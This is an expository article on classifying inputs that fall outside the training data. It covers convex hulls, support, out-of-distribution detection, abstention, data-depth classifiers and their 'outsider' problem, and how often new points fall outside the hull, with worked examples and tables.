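# Classifying inputs that lie outside the training data: the outsider problem, fallback classifiers and abstention

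## What it means for an input to lie outside the training data

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input, which may be a photograph, a blood test or an email, to one of a fixed list of classes. It uses numbers computed from the input, called features, so each input is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. A statistician or engineer builds the rule from a training sample, a set of inputs whose classes are known, and then applies it to new inputs. Most classifiers also return a confidence score with the label. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) examines a common choice of score for neural networks, the largest of the class probabilities that the network computes.

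Standard practice assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training sample. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this the closed-set assumption, and it often fails. A network trained to tell cats from dogs will eventually receive an image of a horse, and may label it a dog with high confidence. Some other classifiers use data depth, a score from 0 to 1 for how central a point is in a cloud of data. A new point can have zero depth in every class, which leaves these classifiers no basis for labeling it. Statisticians call such a point an outsider. People describe both kinds of input as "outside the training data", but the phrase has several meanings, and an input may fit only some of them.

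### Three boundaries

Suppose the training inputs are independent draws from a probability distribution $P$. The support of $P$ is the smallest closed region that contains all of its probability, so $P$ never produces an input outside it. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) takes its test inputs from outside the support, where the training density is zero.

Nobody observes $P$, however, only a sample from it. The convex hull is a boundary that anyone can compute from the sample alone. It is the smallest convex set containing the sample points or, as Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, puts it, the set of all their weighted averages. In one dimension it is the interval from the smallest value to the largest; in two it is the shape of a rubber band stretched round pins. Listing the faces of a hull in many dimensions is computationally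 hopeless, but Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, point out that testing a single point is cheap. The point $z$ lies in the hull of $x_1, \dots, x_n$ exactly when there are weights $y_i$ with

$$z = \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i y_i = 1, \qquad y_i \ge 0,$$

and a linear program either finds such weights or proves that none exist. The last condition matters. With negative weights allowed, the same equations reach every point of the line, plane or higher flat space through the data, which is usually far more than the hull.

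A high-density region is the set of points where the density of $P$ exceeds some threshold. *Bridging Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Statistical Estimation via Constrained Matrix Convex Generators* (2026) gives the usual way to set the threshold, which is to choose a share of the probability, say 99%, and raise the threshold as far as possible while the region still holds that share. This gives the smallest region by volume that holds the chosen share. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution the region is convex, but for a mixture of several Gaussians it can consist of separate pieces. This third boundary is needed because some distributions, including Gaussians, have positive density everywhere, so their support is the whole space and no input lies outside it.

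The encoding of clock times shows how the support can differ from the hull. Programmers often encode the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, so that 23:59 lands next to 00:00. The support is then the circle itself. Suppose a training sample has one point at each full hour. The centre of the circle is outside the support because it corresponds to no time, but it lies inside the hull because it is the average of noon and midnight. Half past three is a valid time, yet it lies outside the hull, whose edge runs straight from three o'clock to four o'clock and cuts inside the arc. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also uses a circle to show that any point of a finite sample from it falls outside the hull of the others unless two points coincide exactly.

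Half past three lies outside the hull by less than 1% of the radius, and its nearest training point is 0.13 radii away. The centre is inside the hull but a full radius from every training point. Barbiero and colleagues warn that a model may do better on a point slightly outside the hull than on one inside it where the data are sparse, though they expect points outside to be harder in most practical cases. *Everything all at once* (2025), which concerns mixtures of environmental exposures, concedes that parts of the hull may hold little or no data but still treats predictions there as easier to accept than predictions outside the hull.

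Rare cases cause a different disagreement. If 200 adults in a sample are between 150 and 196 cm tall, a person of 203 cm is outside the sample's hull and outside a 99% high-density region for adult height, but clearly inside the support. When the support is convex, as here, the sample's hull always lies within it and is usually smaller. *Unconstrained support points can leave a convex support* (2026) distinguishes the hull from the support because points can satisfy every real constraint on the data and still fall outside the sample's hull.

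The hull is easy to compute but often irrelevant. The support and the high-density region are closer to what people care about, but they have to be estimated. *Local Support Learning* (Ben-Kish, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to estimate a support. One draws a ball of fixed radius around every training point and takes the union, and the other fits a density and cuts it off at a threshold. The aim was to build a gate that switches on a language model's newly trained weights only for inputs like the new training data. Training can penalise the gate for staying shut on those data but not for opening too widely elsewhere, because the data contain no examples from elsewhere. A gate that is always open therefore makes no training errors, so the limit has to come from an assumption, such as the radius of the balls or the shape of the density. The paper's density-based gate still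 opened on about 16% of the tokens (word fragments) from unrelated tasks.

### One hull or several

With more than one class, there is also a choice between drawing a hull around each class and drawing one around all the training data. Suppose class A has training values between 1 and 3 on some measurement, and class B has values between 7 and 9. A new input at 5 is outside the hull of each class, but it is in the middle of the pooled hull, which runs from 1 to 9.

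Pokotylo, Mozharovskyi and Dyckerhoff (2016), in *Depth and Depth-Based Classification with R-Package ddalpha*, compute depth separately for each class, so they are concerned with points that lie outside every class hull. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use the hull of the whole dataset, and call a prediction interpolation if the input lies inside it and extrapolation if it does not. This pooled hull contains each class hull, so any input outside it is also outside every class hull. The reverse is not always true, as the input at 5 shows. On the same data, the share of points outside every class hull is therefore at least as large as the share outside the pooled hull, but knowing one share gives little information about the other.

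### Where an input lies and where it came from

Support, hull and high-density region all concern where an input lies, whereas an out-of-distribution input is defined by its source, a distribution other than the one that produced the training data. Such an input may therefore lie anywhere, including in the middle of the training data.

It also takes a decision to say which distribution counts. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) leaves that to the application, and observes that most work in the field has new classes in mind, like the horse among cats and dogs. A smaller body of work looks at covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs while the correct label of each input stays the same. (Where labels are partly random, the probability of each label given the input stays the same.)

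The REx paper gives a toy example, to which numbers are added here. The input is 0 in 20% of cases, 1 in 40% and 2 in 40%, and half the cases at each value have label 1. If the shares of inputs 0 and 1 swap, to 40% and 20%, while the labels at each value remain evenly split, that is covariate shift. Every input still lies inside the old support, and the best rule for labelling it has not changed. If instead the shares stay the same but 70% of the cases at input 2 now have label 1, the relation between input and label has changed, and the inputs alone cannot reveal this.

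Being out of distribution is different from being misclassified. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) notes that the standard detection task defines a perfect detector without reference to the classifier it protects. Such a detector would flag an out-of-distribution input even if the classifier labels it correctly, and pass an in-distribution input even if the classifier gets it wrong.

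### Far from the data, or hard to call

Many familiar errors come from ambiguity. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for withholding a label. The first is that the classifier cannot tell the classes apart in some region, either because they overlap there or because its family of rules is too simple to follow the true boundary. A handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous in this way, even if the training sample holds hundreds like it. The second reason is that the input is too unlike anything in the training sample, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a digit classifier.

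More labelled examples would help a classifier with shoes but not with digits that look halfway between a 1 and a 7, because the new examples of those digits would still be a mixture of 1s and 7s. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) tested the claim about ambiguous digits by training networks on increasingly large portions of a handwritten digit dataset to which they had added deliberately ambiguous examples. They measured the density of the training data around an input, using the network's internal features, and the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the network gives the classes similar probabilities. With more data, density rose while entropy stayed roughly the same.

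They also found that entropy, which did identify the ambiguous digits, did not reliably identify pictures of clothing. It could be low, high or anything between, and it varied among networks trained on the same data. There is little reason to expect better, because the probability of label $y$ given input $x$ is $p(x,y)/p(x)$, which is zero divided by zero where the training distribution gives $x$ no probability. The training distribution therefore does not determine whether a shoe is more likely to be a 1 or a 7, although a network will still produce an answer.

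Scores based on distance have the opposite weakness. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) found that scores based on class probabilities separated ambiguous images from ordinary ones well, while three scores that compare an input with the training data did this badly but were good at finding out-of-distribution images. In the earlier example, a method that splits its probability evenly between A and B for the input at 5 treats an outsider as ambiguous, as if the training data contained many such inputs with mixed labels. A method that measures distance to the centre of each class treats a truly ambiguous input as an outsider, because the input sits between two centres and looks far from both. Mukhoti and colleagues raise that objection against an earlier distance-based network.

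### What a system can do with such an input

The simplest response is to label the input anyway, as most classifiers do by default. Another is to use a fallback classifier, a separate rule for inputs that the main classifier cannot or should not label. Pokotylo and colleagues give the example of a point that has zero depth in each of two classes but visibly belongs with one of them. Copying the label of the nearest training point would most probably label it correctly. They call this step "outsider treatment".

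The system can also abstain by returning no label. Researchers also call this rejection, and the idea dates back to at least 1970. A common version, set out in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), abstains whenever the largest class probability falls below a threshold. Given how entropy performed on clothing, this rule should catch ambiguous inputs more reliably than distant ones. Finally, the system can hand the input to another model or a person, so that the input gets a label even though the classifier abstains. The best response depends on how serious errors and refusals are and how much human attention each response takes.

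Three quantities describe how an abstaining system performs. Coverage is the share of inputs that receive a label. Selective risk is the error rate among those labelled inputs. False rejection is abstaining on an input that does come from the training distribution, and its rate is the share of such inputs on which the system abstains. Imagine 1,000 inputs, of which 900 come from the training distribution and 100 belong to no known class, so that any label for them is wrong:

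| Source of the input | Labelled correctly | Labelled wrongly | No label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | 836 | 28 | 36 | 900 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 16 | 84 | 100 |
| All | 836 | 44 | 120 | 1,000 |

The system labels 880 inputs, so coverage is 88%. It gets 44 of them wrong, a selective risk of 5%. It abstains on 36 of the 900 genuine inputs, a false rejection rate of 4%. If it had to label every input, the 84 foreign inputs it abstained on would all become errors, and the error rate would be at least 12.8%.

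Selective risk is hard to interpret without coverage, because a system that labels only its single easiest input will look almost perfect. Selective risk also depends on the mix of inputs. A test on the 900 genuine inputs alone would have given a selective risk of 3.2% and a coverage of 96%, both better than the system's results when foreign inputs are included.

The false rejection rate includes every rejected input that came from the same source as the training data, whether or not the classifier would have labelled it correctly. Some of the 36 may be digits halfway between a 1 and a 7, for which abstaining was sensible, but they still count as false rejections. Some false rejections may also be by design. *AnyGoal* (2026) sets its density threshold at the first percentile of the densities of its own reference points, so about one in a hundred of those points falls below it.

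## Why points outside the convex hull get zero depth in every class

The usual conditions on a data depth allow it to be positive outside the convex hull. Pokotylo and colleagues require that the depth stay the same when the data and the point undergo the same shift or invertible linear map, that it never rise along a ray leading away from the deepest point, that it tend to zero at infinity, and that it meet a technical condition about limits. Several depths satisfy all of these conditions and are positive everywhere, but three of the best-known ones, Tukey, simplicial and zonoid depth, are zero everywhere outside the hull.

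### Three depths that vanish outside the hull

Tukey depth, also called halfspace depth, is easiest to see on a line. Count the share of the data at or below a point and the share at or above it, and take the smaller of the two. The median is then the deepest point. With more features, as Cuesta-Albertos and Nieto-Reyes (2007), in *The random Tukey depth*, explain, one projects the data and the point onto a line in every possible direction and takes the lowest score. For a sample $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in $d$ dimensions,

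$$D_T(z) = \min_{\|u\|=1} \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : \langle u, x_i\rangle \le \langle u, z\rangle\}.$$

Each direction $u$ defines a halfspace, which is everything on or to one side of a flat boundary through $z$. The depth of $z$ is the smallest share of the data in any such halfspace.

If $z$ lies outside the hull, a hyperplane separates it from the hull, so there is a direction $u$ with $\langle u, z\rangle < \langle u, x_i\rangle$ for every $i$. The halfspace $\{x : \langle u, x\rangle \le \langle u, z\rangle\}$ contains $z$ but no data, so the depth of $z$ is zero. Conversely, if some halfspace containing $z$ contains no data, every data point lies strictly on the other side, and so does every weighted average of the data points, so $z$ is outside the hull. A point inside the hull therefore has a Tukey depth of at least $1/n$.

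*Data Depth as a Risk* (2025) equivalently describes the Tukey depth of $z$ as twice the error rate of the best linear classifier for telling $z$ apart from the sample, where $z$ carries half of the total weight and the sample points share the other half. A depth of zero therefore means that a linear classifier can separate $z$ from the sample perfectly.

Simplicial depth counts simplices, which are segments on a line, triangles in a plane and tetrahedra in space. It is the share of all simplices with corners in the sample that contain $z$:

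$$D_S(z) = \binom{n}{d+1}^{-1} \sum_{i_1 < \dots < i_{d+1}} \mathbf{1}\{z \in \mathrm{conv}(x_{i_1}, \dots, x_{i_{d+1}})\}.$$

Here conv denotes the convex hull. Each of these simplices lies inside the hull of the whole sample, so a point outside the hull is in none of them. Conversely, by Carathéodory's theorem, every point in the hull lies in at least one.

A point in the hull is a weighted average of the data, usually for many different sets of weights $p_i$. Zonoid depth uses the most even set:

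$$D_Z(z) = \Big( \min_{p} \max_i \, n p_i \Big)^{-1}.$$

At the sample mean, all the weights can equal $1/n$, which gives a depth of 1. At a corner of the hull, a single data point must have all the weight, which gives a depth of $1/n$. Outside the hull, no valid weights exist, so the definition sets the depth to zero. Liu, Li and Liu (2017), in *A new class of L_q-norm zonoid depths*, attribute this "outside problem" to the rule that weights can't be negative. Allowing negative weights and taking absolute values in the formula would remove the zero, but they note that the result no longer meets all the conditions for a depth.

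With 1,000 training points, Tukey and zonoid depth both fall from 0.001 to 0 as a point leaves the hull at a corner. Both depths are zero everywhere outside the hull, so a point just outside it gets the same score as one a million units away.

### Classifying in depth space

A depth-based classifier uses the depth of each point computed separately in each class. With two classes $X_1$ and $X_2$, it represents the point $z$ as the pair $(D(z \mid X_1), D(z \mid X_2))$. These pairs are points in depth space, which is a unit square for two classes, and a plot of them is called a DD-plot. Depth space has one dimension per class, regardless of how many features the original data had.

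The simplest rule assigns a point to the class in which it is deepest, so the boundary is the diagonal of the square. Pokotylo and colleagues cite a proof that, for several definitions of depth, this rule's error rate approaches the lowest possible as the sample grows if the classes are equally common and have elliptical distributions that differ only in location. If one class is more spread out or more common than the other, the diagonal may be the wrong boundary.

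Li, Cuesta-Albertos and Liu therefore proposed in 2012 to fit the boundary to the data. Their DD-classifier draws a polynomial curve of degree up to three through the origin of the DD-plot, choosing the curve that misclassifies the fewest training points. The number of errors jumps as the curve moves, so they smooth the count with a logistic function to make the search easier. Pokotylo and colleagues warn that the result can depend on the amount of smoothing and on where the search starts. *Local depth-based classification of directional data* (2026) adapts the method to data that consist of directions.

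*Fast nonparametric classification based on data depth* (Lange, Mosler and Mozharovskyi, 2014) replaces the single hard search with a series of easy ones. Its DDα-procedure first extends the two depths with their powers and products, which up to degree two gives the five features $D_1$, $D_2$, $D_1^2$, $D_1 D_2$ and $D_2^2$. For each pair of features that involves both classes, it then finds the straight line through the origin that misclassifies the fewest training points, which only requires a search over one angle. It keeps the best pair and merges it into one new feature, the signed distance from the line. It then pairs this new feature with each of the remaining ones and repeats the search. It stops when the number of errors no longer falls or the features run out.

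Mozharovskyi, Mosler and Lange (2014), in *Classifying real-world data with the DDα-procedure*, illustrate this with 200 women, 68 of whom had diabetes, and seven measurements for each woman. The procedure reduced the seven measurements to two Tukey depths, approximated by a method described below. It chose the two depths themselves in the first step and their product in the second, and then it stopped. The final rule therefore looks at the sign of

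$$a D_1 + b D_2 + c D_1 D_2,$$

assigning one class if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative.

For an outsider both depths are zero, so the sum is zero whatever the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$. The same is true of every rule the procedure can produce, because none of them has a constant term. Lange and colleagues leave it out deliberately, because they see zero depth in both classes as no reason to prefer either. Adding a constant would not help much. It would give every outsider the same label, because the step into depth space sends them all to the same point. The rule that picks the class with the highest depth also fails, since every outsider produces a tie.

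### An example on the line

Let class A consist of the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and class B of 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. The table gives the depths of five points in class A. All five have depth zero in class B.

| Point | Tukey depth in A | Simplicial depth in A | Zonoid depth in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 7/10 | 3/5 |
| 3 | 3/5 | 4/5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

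The point 3 has Tukey depth 3/5, because three values of A are at or below it and three are at or above it. Its simplicial depth is 8/10, because eight of the ten segments that join two values of A contain it, all but those from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 5. Its zonoid depth is 1, because it is the mean of A.

With Tukey depth, the point 3 maps to (3/5, 0) in depth space. All of class A lies on the horizontal axis and all of class B on the vertical one, so any rising line through the origin separates the ten training points without error. The points 6 and 14 both map to (0, 0), so the classifier cannot distinguish them. The point 14 is 3 units from the nearest member of B and 9 from the nearest member of A, so most people would readily assign it to B. But the point 6 is 1 unit from the nearest member of either class and 3 units from either mean, so its position favours neither label.

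The perfect training score doesn't reveal this problem, because every training point lies in the hull of its own class and so has positive depth there. Only points that were not used to form the hulls can be outsiders. If we remove 11 from class B and treat it as a new input, it becomes an outsider too.

### Testing for the hull exactly

The linear program for hull membership has one unknown weight per training point and $d+1$ equations, one for each feature and one that makes the weights add up to 1. Running the program once per class shows whether a point lies outside every class hull. If it finds weights for any class, the point is an insider.

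When no valid weights exist, Farkas' lemma, a result in linear programming, guarantees a direction and a threshold that separate the point from the whole sample. The point's side is the empty halfspace from the proof about Tukey depth. For the point 6 and class B, a threshold of 6.5 is enough. The test also computes zonoid depth if the program minimizes the largest weight instead of accepting any valid weights. In timings by Pokotylo and colleagues, with samples of up to 1,000 points and up to five dimensions, adding dimensions slowed the computation of zonoid depth far less than that of Tukey or simplicial depth.

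It is easy to check whether a Tukey depth is zero, but much harder to compute a positive one. Briend, Lugosi and Oliveira (2023), in *On the quality of randomized approximations of Tukey's depth*, note that even approximating it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm has a running time that stays manageable as the dimension grows. Pokotylo and colleagues report 16.1 seconds for the exact depth of a single point in a sample of 160 points with five features, a large improvement on an earlier algorithm. A classifier has to compute the depth of every training point in every class.

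### How random directions hide outsiders

Most users therefore approximate the Tukey depth. Cuesta-Albertos and Nieto-Reyes define the random Tukey depth as the lowest one-dimensional depth over $k$ randomly chosen directions. A minimum over some directions cannot be lower than the minimum over all of them, so the random depth is never below the true depth. It falls towards the true depth as $k$ grows.

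The approximation therefore gives an outsider zero depth in every class only if, for each class, at least one of the random directions leaves the whole class on one side of the outsider. Briend and colleagues construct an example in which such directions are rare. They place points along the parabola with coordinates $i/n$ and $a(i/n)^2$, remove one from the middle and consider its depth among the rest. The removed point is outside the hull of the others because the curve bends away from the segment joining its neighbours. If the curve is nearly flat, the point is only just outside.

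With six points and $a = 0.8$, the directions that show the depth is zero cover about 9 of the 360 degrees, so there is a 7% chance that a hundred random directions all miss them. If the curve is ten times flatter, they cover about 1.5 degrees, and the chance rises to roughly two in three. For any fixed number of random directions, a flat enough curve makes it likely that they all miss.

The parabola is contrived, but the same problem arises with ordinary-looking data in high dimensions. Briend and colleagues also consider data spread evenly over a cube and a point at the centre of one face. The point's depth is zero because no data lie beyond the face, but its random Tukey depth stays at 1/4 or more, with high probability, unless the number of directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The point is extreme along only one axis, and in high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular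 to that axis, so the point looks fairly central after projection. In 100 dimensions, a rough calculation with a normal approximation gives it a random Tukey depth of about 1/4 even after 10,000 random directions.

Briend and colleagues also show that, for a broad family of distributions that includes Gaussians, a fixed number of directions is enough to give most points a low random depth when the dimension is high. This helps rank points, but the outsider test requires a depth of exactly zero.

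This may explain why recommendations for $k$ differ so much. Cuesta-Albertos and Nieto-Reyes concluded that 36 directions were enough for samples of up to 1,000 points. They used simulated data with up to 50 features and checked when the ranking of points stopped getting closer to a reference ranking. Mozharovskyi and colleagues, who had to separate real classes and deal with outsiders, used 10,000 directions, which they describe as a compromise between accuracy and computing time.

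A hidden outsider still gets a label. It goes to the class in which its random depth is positive, or, if its depth is positive in both classes, the fitted boundary decides. Mozharovskyi and colleagues point out that using fewer directions makes the depths less accurate but leaves fewer points for a fallback classifier. On their real datasets, a moderate number of directions worked best. They also argue that overestimating the depth of a few training points does little harm to the boundary, because the DDα-procedure only counts which side each point falls on. The trade-off looks worse for a system meant to abstain on outsiders, because it labels each hidden outsider when it should abstain.

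R Documentation's *Classify using DD-Classifier* describes a function in ddalpha, a package for the statistical language R. The function's use.convex option determines whether an outsider is a point outside every class hull or a point whose computed depth is zero in every class. The two definitions give the same result for zonoid depth but can differ for random Tukey depth. The default is computed depth, so anyone using random Tukey depth who wants to catch every point outside the hulls has to change the setting.

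### Why statisticians keep these depths

Other depths produce no outsiders, but Mozharovskyi and colleagues give two reasons for accepting the zeros: the shape of the data and resistance to outliers. They plot depth contours for a group of blood donors by number of donations and months since the first donation, which form a lopsided cloud. The contours of Tukey depth follow the shape of the cloud. Mahalanobis depth, which measures distance from the mean in units of the data's spread, always gives ellipses. Spatial and projection depth, which are also positive everywhere, give nearly symmetric contours.

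The second reason does not apply to zonoid depth. If someone mistypes the 5 in class A as 50, the deepest point by Tukey or simplicial depth is still 3, but by zonoid depth it moves to the new mean, 12. Lange and colleagues, who used zonoid depth for its speed and theoretical properties, acknowledge this weakness and advise removing outliers first where it matters.

Even Tukey depth resists bad values only in the middle of the data, not at the edge. The typing error moves the upper end of class A's hull from 5 to 50. The points 6 and 14, which were outside both hulls, now have a Tukey depth of 1/5 in A and still zero in B, so the classifier assigns both to A. By any common-sense reading, that label is wrong for 14.

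The benefit of using a depth that follows the shape of the data depends on the distribution. *Nonparametrically consistent depth-based classifiers* (2012) notes that existing depth-based classifiers were guaranteed to reach the lowest possible error only for elliptical distributions, where Mahalanobis depth does just as well. A simulation by Pokotylo and colleagues is consistent with this. They drew two classes from elliptical distributions, tested only points inside the hull of the training data, and assigned each point to the class in which it was deepest. Depths with some ellipticity or symmetry built in generally had the lowest error rates, although most of them did poorly when the tails were very heavy. The case for Tukey depth is therefore strongest when classes are asymmetric, as they are in the blood donor data.

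The developers of these methods have also become more relaxed about outsiders. Lange and colleagues wrote that outsiders can be neither counted as correctly classified nor ignored, and they labelled every one by some other rule. Pokotylo and colleagues, who include one of the same authors, argue that producing outsiders is not necessarily a shortcoming. A large number of outsiders in a validation test may mean that the classifier is badly tuned, but if the test shows they are extremely rare, a new one may not fit the data at all, and the user may prefer to flag it rather than classify it. Their package can return "Ignored" instead of a label.

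Using a score of zero as a flag is reasonable but crude. It flags 14, which is easy to label, as well as 6, which is not, and it would also flag 11.01. The flag also loses most of its value as a warning when ordinary inputs trigger it constantly, which often happens with many features and a modest sample.

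## How often new points fall outside the convex hull

If a system abstains on every outsider, its false rejection rate is the share of ordinary inputs (those from the same source as the training data) that are outsiders. For a single hull, this share has an exact formula with a short derivation.

### Counting vertices

Draw $n+1$ points independently from a continuous distribution, so that no two coincide. A vertex of their hull is a corner, meaning a point that is not a weighted average of the others. The last point drawn is therefore a vertex exactly when it lies outside the hull of the first $n$. The order of drawing makes no difference, so all $n+1$ points have the same chance $p$ of being a vertex, and the expected number of vertices is $(n+1)p$. Hence

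$$P\big(x_{n+1} \notin \mathrm{conv}(x_1,\dots,x_n)\big) = \frac{E[N_{n+1}]}{n+1},$$

where $N_{n+1}$ is the number of vertices of the hull of all $n+1$ points. Bradley Efron published this identity in 1965, and Buchta (2021), in *The Duality of the Volumes and the Numbers of Vertices*, explains it in much the same way.

On a line, the hull of $n$ training values always has two vertices, the smallest value and the largest, so the chance that a new value falls outside it is $2/(n+1)$, whatever the shape of the distribution. With 999 training values, that chance is 0.2%.

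With more features, the chance that a new point falls outside the hull does depend on the distribution, and it rises quickly. Cowan (2008), in *Recurrence relationships for the mean number of faces and vertices*, notes that up to $d+1$ points in $d$ dimensions are all vertices of their hull, so the hull of $d$ points or fewer never contains a new point. Adding a few more points helps only a little. For points spread evenly over a three-dimensional ball, Cowan gives an expected 4.94 vertices for five points and 5.81 for six. By the identity, the hull of four random points contains a fifth 1.3% of the time, and the hull of five contains a sixth 3.1% of the time.

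The identity also gives a quick estimate for real data, which is the number of hull vertices in the training sample divided by the sample size. This is the same as leaving out each point in turn and counting how often it falls outside the hull of the rest. With several classes, an outsider must lie outside every class hull, so the fraction of a class's points that are vertices of its hull is only an upper limit on how often its new members will be outsiders.

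### How many points a ball needs

Mathematicians have studied points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in $d$ dimensions in most detail. Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 that if $d$ is large and a sample has fewer than about $2^{d/2}/d$ points, then almost certainly every point is a vertex of the convex hull, meaning that none lies inside the hull of the others. This threshold is about 51 points for $d = 20$, 670,000 for $d = 50$ and $10^{13}$ for $d = 100$.

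The threshold in this theorem is where the first few points that are not vertices appear. Balestriero and colleagues misread it as the point at which a single new draw goes from almost certainly outside the hull to almost certainly inside. By the identity, if about one point in $n+1$ is not a vertex, a new point has only about one chance in $n+1$ of falling inside the hull, which for $d = 50$ is one in 670,000.

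An even chance takes vastly more data. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, proved that with

$$n = \left(\frac{d}{2x}\right)^{d/2}$$

points, the hull covers a share of the ball that approaches $e^{-x}$ as $d$ grows. For evenly spread points, that share is also the chance that a new point lands inside. Setting it to one half gives the last column of this table.

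| Dimension | Points below which nearly every sample consists only of vertices | Points needed for half of new draws to land inside |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51 | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| 50 | 670,000 | 10³⁹ |
| 100 | 10¹³ | 10⁹³ |

The formula is exact only in the limit, so the last column could be off by several orders of magnitude. An error of that size hardly matters, because nobody will collect $10^{39}$ training examples. The correct threshold supports the paper's argument much more strongly than the paper's misreading of it does.

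The shape of the distribution strongly affects both how many points are needed to "cover" it and what covering it means. Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid showed in *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube* that the hull of randomly drawn corners of a $d$-dimensional cube fills almost the whole volume once the sample exceeds about $1.213^d$ points. For $d = 100$ that is roughly 250 million, a realistic size for a dataset. But a new random corner lies outside the hull unless the sample already includes that corner. The cube has about $10^{30}$ corners, so nearly every new draw would fall outside the hull of a sample that size, even though the hull fills almost all of the cube.

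### Outsiders in fifty real tasks

Real features are correlated and unevenly spread, so theoretical results may not hold for them. Mozharovskyi and colleagues measured the share of outsiders in 50 two-class tasks. They left out each point in turn and counted it as an outsider if it lay outside the convex hulls of both classes, computed from the remaining points. The share ranged from 2.9% to 100%. Outsiders were the majority in 30 of the 50 tasks and made up more than 90% of the data in ten. In six of those ten, every point was an outsider.

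| Task | Features | Cases | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donors | 3 | 748 | 2.9% |
| Two species of iris (setosa and versicolor) | 4 | 100 | 48.0% |
| Diabetes, larger dataset | 8 | 768 | 56.8% |
| Diabetes, the 200 women described earlier | 7 | 200 | 86.0% |
| Vowels | 13 | 990 | 99.7% |
| Heart disease | 13 | 270 | 100% |

These datasets have few features by current standards, but thirteen were enough to make almost every point an outsider, even with 990 cases. The two diabetes rows suggest how much sample size matters. The 200 women are a subsample of the larger dataset, which has one more feature but almost four times as many cases, and its share of outsiders is 29 points lower.

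The lowest figure slightly understates how often new points fall outside the hull, because the blood donor data contain many duplicates. A point with an exact duplicate can never be an outsider, and making all the points distinct would require deleting 246 of the 748 donors. Among donors without a duplicate, the share of outsiders is above 4%. The identity assumes a continuous distribution to rule out duplicates, and counts such as "number of donations" violate that assumption.

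### Do image classifiers extrapolate?

This attracted little attention in machine learning until it became relevant to a popular belief that neural networks are good at interpolation and poor at extrapolation. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes this belief as a folk theory. Balestriero and colleagues set out to show that networks almost never interpolate, if interpolation means classifying points inside the convex hull of the training data.

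They began with simulations to find out which kind of dimension matters. In the first, the data were Gaussian in $d$ dimensions. In the second, the data lay along a one-dimensional path that bends through all $d$ dimensions. In the third, the data were Gaussian but confined to a flat four-dimensional space, while the number of dimensions around it grew. The sample size needed to keep a constant chance of interpolation depended only on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the data. It grew exponentially with $d$ for the bending path, even though a single number is enough to locate any point on the path. In the third simulation, the extra dimensions had no effect. The clock times described earlier show the same effect on a small scale, because they lie on a one-dimensional circle but the smallest flat space that contains it is a plane.

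Even if images occupy only a thin, low-dimensional part of pixel space, that part can bend through thousands of dimensions, so new images can still fall outside the convex hull.

They then tested three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They either cropped the images to a central patch or shrank them, treated each pixel value as a dimension, and gradually increased the number of dimensions to 147. As the number grew, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially, becoming negligible long before the images reached full size.

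A second objection is that a network first turns an image into a list of features, and interpolation might happen among those features rather than among the raw pixels. To test this, the researchers passed the images through ResNet18, a common network that produces 512 features, and picked 10, 20 or 30 of them at random. For comparison, they used random linear mixtures of the pixels. The table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull of the training images.

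| Images | Features | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random mixtures | 83 | 12 | 0 |
| MNIST | Trained network | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random mixtures | 89 | 41 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained network | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Random mixtures | 81 | 48 | 22 |
| ImageNet | Trained network | 90 | 26 | 1 |

A point inside a hull stays inside when some of the coordinates are dropped. Any image that is outside in 30 dimensions is therefore outside in all 512, so the last column overstates how many test images lie inside the hull of the full feature space. Many ImageNet test images fell outside the hull even though the training set had a million images. Each hull also pools the training images from all classes, so the share of test images outside every class hull is at least as high.

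Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current models almost always extrapolate, meaning that new inputs fall outside the convex hull of the training data. They also conclude that this kind of extrapolation is a poor indicator of performance, since the models perform so well.

### How far outside, and whether it matters

*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) also finds that test images lie outside the hull, but interprets this differently. Every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 was outside the hull of its dataset's training set. For CIFAR-10, this was also true in the space of the 64 features that a trained network computes just before its final layer.

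Yousefzadeh also measured how far each test image was from the hull by finding the closest weighted average of training images. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units away, while two training images are 4,838 units apart on average and the closest pair is 701 apart. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021) reported in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* that the distances range from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter. Random points would be much farther out, so the test images are clearly related to the training images, but the distances are too large to dismiss as noise.

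A classifier's decision boundaries are the surfaces where it switches from one label to another. Training examples fix these boundaries fairly well inside the hull. If every test image lies outside, accuracy depends on how the boundaries continue beyond the hull, and a theory of why networks generalise has to explain that continuation. Yousefzadeh suggests that modern networks may need their very large number of parameters to shape it.

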